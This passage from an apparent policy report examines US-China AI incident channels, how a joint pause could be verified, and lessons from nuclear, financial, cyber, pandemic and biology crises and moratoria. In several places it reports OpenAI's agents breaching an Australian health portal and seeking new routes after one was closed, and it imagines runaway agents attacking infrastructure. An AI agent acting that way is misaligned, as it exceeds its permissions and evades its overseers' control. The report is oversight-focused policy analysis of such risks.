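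The September texts leave out most of what a duty officer would need. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what notice each side would give. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides whether a threat to national security is serious. China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. Bessent leads the American side, but China had not clearly named anyone to take the calls.

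As of November 17, the day before the leaders gathered in Shenzhen, public statements had not named the channel's staff, defined a reportable incident or explained what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some of these details may have been settled privately. Keeping the reporting threshold secret could even be sensible, since publishing it would let each side know how much it could leave unreported. But the channel needs staff, and the companies that will notice most incidents need to know whom to tell.

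The choice of ministries also matters. China's commerce ministry said the first AI talks took place under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). These officials meet often and know each other, but a trade ministry is not an emergency watch centre, and a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. After the experience of 2023, it would be safer to give the incident channel its own staff and an explicit promise to keep it open when other talks break down.

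### Several accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how they differed in public. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said there was agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

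A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such pledge in the written statements released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

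These accounts are compatible, since leaders often agree on a principle in conversation and leave the text to their staff. But none of them is specific enough for an officer to act on in an emergency. "Involved" might mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person switched the system on. In the cargo ship case, people were involved from the beginning and still nearly boarded the ship.

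### Arrangements that leave out a rival

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts could have helped Australia in the summer, if it had existed then and OpenAI had kept it, but it does little for a halt that needs the United States and China.

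On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN's main advantage over the Paris Call is that both rivals belong to it. But Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier, and Guterres cannot require any state to negotiate.

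The network of AI security institutes does more technical work. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, founded it in November 2024 and have tested models together. Their experts could probably help diagnose a dangerous model within days. But China was not a founding member, and the joint tests were meant to improve evaluation methods rather than to rehearse an emergency.

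| Arrangement | Staff | Procedure | Trigger | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Operators on duty day and night | Written messages, with prompt delivery to the leader | Left to the leaders | Hourly messages |
| US-China incident channel | None named in public | None published | A serious incident, undefined | None announced |
| US-China dialogue | Officials from the trade talks | Periodic meetings | None | None announced |
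| Paris Call | None announced | A promise to share alerts | A serious incident, with no common risk limits | None announced |
| UN call | None yet | To be negotiated | None | None |
| Network of AI security institutes | Experts at the national institutes | Joint testing of models | None for emergencies | Joint model tests, but no known emergency drill |

The hotline had no formal trigger either, and it worked. Presidents did not need one because their own forces would tell them about a missile launch or a naval attack. With AI, company employees will often be the first to know about an emergency. Al-Sayed therefore thinks the 1987 model is pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable to the state, because the government might otherwise have no warning to pass on.

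### What verification would need before a pause

Rival governments can use an incident channel to make claims to each other, but a coordinated pause also requires evidence that the other side has stopped. Much of the equipment for collecting that evidence would have to be in place beforehand.

Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced AI chips are. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model, would then take 100 days on about 29,000 chips. If a country owned two million such chips and its inventory missed only 2% of them, the missing 40,000 could finish the run in 72 days. An inventory that officials put together in the first week of a crisis would probably miss more. Governments would do better to record chips when they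 are made and sold, and to update the record when the chips move.

Inspectors would then have to visit the data centres. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how they can do so without learning every secret. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years and checked what left the gate, but could not walk freely through the production halls. The equivalent for AI might be to meter a building's electricity, count chips that are switched off, or limit the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model, none of which requires reading a model's weights.

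It is harder to tell what a chip is doing than whether it is running. Serving customers and training a model used to look fairly different from outside, but in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does for customers. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest pause to verify, but it is also the most disruptive because it turns off services that people rely on. Allowing those services to continue would make a pause less disruptive but would require more intrusive inspection.

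Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as training. They could limit the number of computing operations, but such a limit misses improvements in method, and a developer can evade it by splitting one run into several smaller ones. A limit on the pace of AI improvement would be harder still to apply. METR could estimate that pace only roughly, even while working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, and a suspicious government with less access could hardly do better. Barnett and Scher list as an open question which computing power inspectors would have to monitor once a halt begins.

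Politics may be a greater obstacle than technology. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Chips, which inspectors would have to count first, are also among the two countries' most contentious subjects. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls out of the September talks, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips were still unresolved after Shenzhen. Excluding chips was probably necessary to get an incident channel, but a serious pause would soon have to address them.

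The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1963. Both wanted to ban nuclear tests, but the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. So they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and both went on testing underground. A first agreement on AI might likewise cover activities that are visible without inspectors, such as releasing a model or building a very large data centre. Like underground tests, training in existing data centres would then be left out, and it could be the more dangerous activity.

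Imperfect verification can replace some of the trust if it catches a breach early enough for the other side to resume work without having lost much. The 40,000 hidden chips would draw perhaps 50 megawatts, which intelligence agencies might notice within weeks if they knew where to look. But measuring power use would not reveal a small team that found a better training method during the pause, and both governments would have to accept some risk of that.

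### Why neither might stop, and what they could still agree on

A good deal of evidence supports the sceptical view that neither state would stop. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and said that lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

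The American lead is also small by some measures. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' votes. A gap of that size means users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. Votes on chatbot answers don't reliably measure military or scientific ability, but the closer a rival seems, the more a government will worry about losing its lead during a pause.

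Without an agreement, states might try to slow each other's AI development by force. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries do this by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, and they rate its risk of war as high. Each side would be looking for signs of sabotage, so an AI agent that broke into a rival's data centre by accident would be especially easy to mistake for a deliberate attack.

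Limited notification could help governments that have no intention of pausing. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the planned dialogue and channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the chance of accidental escalation, rather than as arms control. By that standard, the lack of any limit on AI is an advantage. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was also a confidence-building measure, and two navies preparing to fight each other kept to it because neither wanted a war over a collision.

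Both governments would benefit from an emergency channel. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington would want Beijing to know within the hour that nobody had ordered the attack, and Beijing would want the information needed to stop it. A short notice could give the affected systems, the time the activity began, the network addresses it came from, whether the developer had shut the agent down, and whom to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

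A government could abuse the channel by attacking on purpose and then sending a notice that blames a runaway model. The recipient would not have to believe the notice, and its defenders could check whether the listed addresses matched their own records and whether the activity stopped when the sender said it would. If both checks held up, they would show that the sender had found the source, but not that the attack was an accident. Accurate notices about earlier, small incidents would make that explanation more credible, so it would be worth using the channel for minor cases well before either side needed it for a serious one.

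## Rules made after nuclear, financial, cyber and pandemic crises

Governments that refuse to discuss a pause today might accept one after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that a crisis could break the deadlock over global AI rules. Drawing on history, they claim that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. If they are right, governments that want a joint pause after an AI disaster will have to rely largely on institutions built before it.

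### How a crisis opens a policy window

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis or other jolt that makes officials notice a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the three "streams" in Kingdon's theory: problems competing for attention, policies already worked out, and the political mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly, and people try to push through the solutions they favour. The AI Kill Switch Act fits this pattern because its text was ready before OpenAI disclosed the July breach.

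Birkland's *After Disaster* defines a potential focusing event precisely enough to measure. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. An alarming test result known only to a developer and a few officials would not qualify, however dangerous the model. But a coordinated pause is best suited to this kind of emergency, so a government that waits for public alarm may miss its best chance to use one.

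Most disasters lead to less policy change than people expect. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities for new policy, and that experience of a problem has to build up first. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own explanation. Even a new law may only give more money to existing programmes. But the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concludes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

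In their study for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that determine how much a crisis changes:

- **Framing.** Leaders present the event as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure.
- **Legitimate authority.** Somebody can make quick decisions that others accept.
- **Ready pathways.** Legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures exist for turning decisions into action.
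- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the important players want to keep the new rules after the fright has passed.

Almost every new body has some kind of predecessor, so the claim about existing institutions needs a strict test. The fairest test is whether the body that acted, or the text it adopted, existed before the crisis.

### Three Mile Island and the utilities' own inspectors

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By most estimates the damage was minor, but support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% of Americans to about 45%, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. The government reorganised its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The essay gives more credit to the industry than to this reform, which it describes as rather ineffective because the regulator still failed to inspect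 some plants and often lacked the knowledge to see what needed changing.

The utilities responded mainly by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, about nine months after the accident. INPO is a clear exception to the claim that crises rarely create institutions. The utilities already had the engineers and the money, but nobody had inspected plants on behalf of the whole industry.

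The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. It found that teams of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, inspected every nuclear site every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities and revealed every site's grade, from one to five. An executive whose plant got a four had to explain it at the meeting, and a five led to a shutdown. INPO kept the grades from the public but told the regulator about serious problems.

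The utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. AI developers may have a similar fear, and there are fewer frontier developers than there were utilities. But American utilities mostly served separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that joint action by oil executives raises more antitrust concerns than joint action by regulated utilities, and that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. Both problems apply to AI. Confidential grades would also do little to reassure a public that distrusts the companies.

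INPO now has trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its supplier scheme. Some of the others said they might join later. If today's leading AI companies founded an inspectorate after an accident, it could also struggle to attract the next generation of startups, one of which might build a dangerous model.

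### Chernobyl and the drafts that were already there

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant had already picked up the radiation. On September 26, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other provides for emergency assistance.

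After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance, within five weeks, by mid-August, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. They had earlier IAEA texts to work from. The IAEA had circulated model assistance agreements in 1967, and in 1984 it published *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements*, which its board had requested in 1982. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered notification, and experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings.

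The notification convention kept some of the 1985 guidelines' wording almost unchanged. The guidelines asked states to report "forthwith" a release that might cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance", and the convention has the same threshold. The guidelines also recommended contacts available day and night, regular tests of the communication links, and advance agreement on language and basic terms. No such arrangements were public for the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

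Wilkinson and colleagues credit the IAEA with providing a place to negotiate, and think the disaster overcame resistance caused by Cold War tensions. The guidelines suggest that East and West had already agreed on much of the substance, but they had not accepted a duty to follow them. When a reporter asked whether the convention would have made any difference in April, IAEA director general Hans Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986)).

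To reach agreement quickly, the conference left out a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to disclose them voluntarily. It also deferred a Dutch proposal that countries report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, passing it to the IAEA's board for later discussion. So the country where the accident happens still has to judge whether it will affect other countries. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in April on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross the border. A government that made the same mistake could fail to report an accident without knowingly breaking the convention.

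This mistake is easier to make with AI. In early July, OpenAI's staff did not understand what their agents' messages meant, and no outside instrument could have shown them. Radiation comes from a plant at a known address under a state's control, and measurements in several countries can settle whether it has escaped. But investigators may argue for weeks about whether an AI system caused an attack and whose system it was.

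Plant operators created another new body after Chernobyl, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989. In both nuclear cases, the industry built something new while governments mainly used what they already had. Binding international rules on the safety of the plants themselves came only in 1994. The IAEA had no comparable draft of those rules ready, and the rules more directly affected how each country ran its reactors.

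### What finance ministers could do in 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, the American government acted much faster with a power it already had than with one Congress had to approve. A 1932 law let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any firm in an emergency, and the Fed had started using that power again in the spring after decades of disuse. The day after Lehman failed, the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress took 18 days to approve a new $700 billion rescue fund, which was fast by its standards. The House of Representatives rejected the first version, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

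International bodies developed in a similar way. G20 finance ministers had met since 1999, and their countries' leaders first met in November 2008. In April 2009 the leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators and finance officials also dating from 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. The Basel Committee, which had set bank standards since the 1970s, published the Basel III rules in December 2010. They require banks to hold more capital against losses and enough cash to survive a short panic. Regulators also score the largest banks, and those above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and a capital surcharge.

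These cases support the claim, with at least one exception. The American reform law of 2010 created a new agency to protect consumers of financial products. The law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed even this agency in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. The same law narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power because many legislators thought the Fed had used it too freely. If a government shuts down an AI model in a crisis, its legislature could likewise weaken that power afterwards.

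Wilkinson and colleagues stress that developing and lower-income countries had little say in rules that affected them. More than 170 members of the United Nations had no seat of their own in the G20, although it included China, India and Brazil and was broader than the G7, the club of rich democracies that had previously led on such matters. If the United States and China wrote the rules for a pause after an AI disaster, even Australia, a rich ally whose health portal an American agent had broken into, might have to accept them.

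AI regulators cannot copy the 2008 financial rescue itself. A central bank can stop a panic by lending money that it creates, but no public authority has an equivalent supply of safe AI models. The developer owns the system and most of the information about it. Officials in 2008 also did much of their hardest work at weekends, while the markets were closed. AI regulators could not count on a similar break, because an AI agent can keep running all weekend.

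The crisis also discredited a voluntary scheme that resembles current AI policy. From 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks that joined the scheme assess their own risks. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated a fall in house prices, and the SEC's chairman ended the scheme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". INPO shows that self-policing can work, but a regulator with legal powers backed INPO.

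### WannaCry and a short burst of attention

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry ransomware began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries. It hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack led to cancelled appointments and operations and cost the NHS £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost reach about $8 billion.

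The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was only seven months old when the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, but it brought together older government teams and could coordinate the response. Wilkinson and colleagues think its technical reputation gave it authority despite its age. Private firms led the early work, and some NHS trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not come soon enough. An independent researcher stopped most of the spread that evening by registering a web address that the ransomware checked before attacking. This partly lucky intervention by an outsider helped at least as much as the new centre did.

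After WannaCry, the UK centralised its response to cyber crises and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. Very little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. They also credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack critical infrastructure such as hospitals, but a UN group of experts had already agreed on that norm in 2015. The next UN group failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after WannaCry. Later that month, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same Windows flaw, which Microsoft had fixed in March.

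WannaCry therefore supports the claim mostly through what didn't happen. It also shows that an easy fix can end pressure for reform. The July 2026 breach ended similarly, because Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI could still switch off its agents.

A harder AI case would differ from WannaCry in two ways. Anyone with a Windows computer could install Microsoft's patch, whereas only the developer can fix a model that runs on the developer's servers. WannaCry also kept checking the same web address because its code did not change. An AI agent that loses one route can look for another, as OpenAI's agents did after the company closed the first.

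### COVID-19 and the agreement nobody can sign yet

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international health emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that states had revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. Although an institution, a treaty and a procedure were already in place, the response was badly disjointed. The WHO could recommend measures but not enforce them, and governments set their own policies on border closures, lockdowns and vaccines. Having procedures ready is therefore not enough when the body in charge of them is weak.

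After COVID-19, states negotiated two texts on pandemics at the World Health Organization (WHO). One was a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, which states adopted in June 2024 and which took effect on September 19, 2025 (WHO, 2025). The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Officials can declare one when the risk of these harms is high, before they occur. The amendments do not bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

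The new treaty has been slower. States set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and aimed to finish by May 2024, according to WHO's *Outcome of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body*. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year late, on May 20, 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). But they left the most contentious part, the terms for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that result, for an annex. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, states cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed a May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them up to another year. In November they reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

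The comparison favours existing institutions, though the treaty also dealt with a harder subject. By the autumn of 2026 the urgency had largely gone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Negotiators who leave the hardest question until the urgency has passed may take a long time to settle it.

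The politics of an AI emergency would probably resemble those of COVID-19 more than those of a nuclear, financial or cyber crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor pandemic response to a dispute over the virus's origin, politicised expertise and governments blaming one another. The dispute over Fable 5 had some of these features within a single country, even though the model had done no known harm. But the pandemic is a poor guide to how fast governments would have to act, because they had weeks of warning from other countries in early 2020 and might have only hours with an escaped model.

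### How well the claim survives

| Crisis | Already in place | New afterwards | Time from the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Federal regulator | INPO | Nine months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA and its guidelines | Two conventions; an operators' association | Five months; three years |
| Lehman's failure, 2008 | Fed's lending power, G20 ministers, Basel Committee | Leaders' summits; Financial Stability Board; Basel III | Two months; seven months; 27 months |
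| WannaCry, 2017 | National Cyber Security Centre, UN norms | Changes to UK crisis response; little internationally | Varied |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO and its health regulations | Amended regulations; Pandemic Agreement, not yet open for signature | 52 months to adoption; 64 months to adoption |

The claim holds fairly well for governments and international bodies, but less well for companies, which twice founded a new organisation after a nuclear accident. The quickest public results came where officials already had a power they could use or a text they could work from. Adoption took anywhere from days to more than five years. These cases cannot show how much the existing institutions contributed.

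Wilkinson and colleagues knew how their three main cases, finance, WannaCry and COVID-19, had turned out, and chose them to differ in global impact and type of response. Four factors that can each be present or absent combine in 16 ways, and three cases can cover at most three of those combinations. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a ready pathway from that of a legitimate authority, or show that all four factors are necessary.

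Knowing the result can also affect how a researcher describes the case. The study attributes the success of financial reform partly to clear causes and to banking failures in all major economies. But the official American inquiry into the crisis produced a majority report and two dissents in 2011 that disagreed about the causes, and Canada and Australia had no major bank failures. Governments cooperated anyway, which is mildly encouraging for AI, where causes will be hard to agree on and the harm may be uneven.

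A larger problem is that the study has no systematic sample of crises that led to no reform, although it includes COVID-19 as a failure and briefly mentions climate change. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of crises happen in fields with a strong institution, and that a quarter of crises lead to reform whether or not the field has one. Someone who looked only at the successful reforms would find that 80% of them happened in fields with a strong institution, and might credit the institutions even though they had made no difference.

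COVID-19 is also an imperfect test of what sudden shocks can do. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it was not a focusing event in the usual sense, because it developed over months, experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm was not confined to one place. Its disappointing results may be weak evidence about a sudden AI disaster, but they could be a better guide to an AI emergency that builds up through many smaller incidents, like those of 2026.

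### Waiting for a crisis or acting before one

Wilkinson and colleagues' example of a ready-made text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases used in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Small island states and a group led by the United States had been proposing versions since 2009. Informal talks alongside the official ones let countries explore positions without committing themselves, and the final deal gave poorer countries more time to comply.

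No disaster preceded the agreement in Kigali, so the example doesn't show that states need a crisis. States wanted to limit HFCs mainly because they warm the climate, since they do little damage to the ozone layer. The amendment succeeded through years of bargaining, an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents in 2013, the availability of substitutes, and a treaty that already had a fund to help poorer countries comply. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 are a closer precedent for an AI emergency, because in that case a shock led states to turn a prepared text into law.

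There is a reasonable case for governments to wait until after a crisis to write rules. A crisis can create political support that no report or summit has produced, and it shows regulators what the danger looks like. Rules written beforehand may restrict harmless work and miss the real threat. The first AI disaster might also be small enough to learn from, as Three Mile Island was.

Nobody can count on that, however, and people can draw too narrow a lesson even from a survivable disaster. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the American government and the oil industry made tankers safer but did too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission. If the first AI disaster were a cyberattack by a runaway agent, legislators might write strict rules for agents but none for models that help design pathogens. Waiting for a disaster also works only if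 people recognise it as an AI disaster and agree on its cause before attention moves on.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 show that governments can pass AI laws before a major AI disaster. But these laws mostly cover transparency, risk management and reporting, which companies accept more readily than a halt. Governments could therefore agree now on contacts, definitions and reporting, which cost little and restrict nobody's research, and give their AI security institutes the staff to use them. They could also draft the terms of a joint pause and decide later whether to adopt them. A draft binds no one, so a government that doubts the danger loses little by helping to write it, and gains some influence over the version that others might adopt in a panic.

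A draft agreement on AI would become outdated much faster than the texts on nuclear accidents or HFCs. Reactors changed little between the 1985 guidelines and the 1986 conventions, but a 2024 definition of a dangerous model might already miss systems that became powerful through new training methods. The main text could specify who must stop, who checks compliance and how a pause ends, and leave the technical thresholds to an annex that experts revise every few months. The experts would need a standing mandate so that their revisions don't have to wait for a new political bargain, as the Pandemic Agreement's annex did.

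## Research moratoria, aircraft groundings and market halts

Anyone drafting the terms of a joint AI pause can learn from earlier deliberate halts in other fields. Biologists have suspended their own experiments, aviation officials have cleared airspace and grounded an airliner model, and stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices fall too far. These halts are easier than an AI pause between the United States and China would be, because hardly any depended on trust between military rivals. But they show what can trigger a halt, who can order it, and why it often lasts longer than planned.

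### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and a colleague had telephoned to object. Within two years, new enzymes let laboratories join DNA from almost any two organisms, and researchers at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

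The academy gave the job to Berg. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a one-page letter to *Science*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One could make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", as people would be if they paused AI work after an alarming test. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year.

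About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, came to that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a tense last morning, with a noon deadline and a statement the organisers had written overnight. The biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on resuming work with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. It relaxed them in 1979, after the experiments had caused no harm.

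The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the seven-month pause as "universally observed". This is hard to prove, because the pause had no inspectors, but cheating would have brought little reward. Biologists earned credit by publishing their evidence, and nobody could publish a deferred experiment without revealing that they had done it. NIH also funded most of the projects and could withdraw its support. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a model without telling anyone how it was trained.

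Commercial interests were only beginning to appear. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thinks the pause worked partly because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition had formed. He doubts that the same approach would succeed in later disputes, which often involve "economic self-interest" and conflicting values. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his point about economic self-interest applies even more strongly to frontier AI.

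At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would slow cancer research and argued that "it behooves us to accept some risk". Other critics thought the scientists were deciding too much by themselves. An activist group, Science for the People, asked the Asilomar participants to continue the pause until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss the request. Afterwards, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. If AI companies and their evaluators ended a pause among themselves, they could expect a similar public argument, probably sooner, since far more people use AI than ever used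 gene splicing.

### Sixty days that became a year

In late 2011, two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. More than half of the few people known to have caught the virus had died. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They had no authority over anyone else, but the field was small enough that the group included most of the people whose participation mattered.

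The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed their rules. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were pointing out in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some authorities had finished their reviews. Forty scientists ended the pause on January 23, 2013, saying that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

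The United States was not yet one of those countries. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund. The voluntary moratorium ended on the same day for Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the American team, but he had to wait for the US government to finish its guidelines because his work was publicly funded.

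Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent analysis, though it thought the year had improved scrutiny of the research. The researchers had set a reasonable condition for restarting, that governments have time to review their policies, but they had appointed no one else to judge whether it had been met. AI companies that paused voluntarily would have the same problem, with much more money at stake.

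### When the funder stops paying

The American government has twice paused risky virus research by withholding money. Epstein (2025) explains the first case in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2014, federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, and found old vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous, but on October 17 the White House stopped funding projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. An AI accident could similarly lead to a pause on a different kind of AI work that people already feared.

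The pause was to last until the government had adopted a new policy. Agencies could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. As Epstein points out, useful work that could wait did not qualify. An AI pause would need a similar exception, for example to let developers repair a dangerous security flaw. The word "urgently" would help keep it narrow.

In January 2017, the White House recommended a review process and said that an agency that adopted it would meet the condition for lifting the pause. The health department took eleven months to adopt one. NIH resumed funding on December 19, 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017), 38 months after the pause began.

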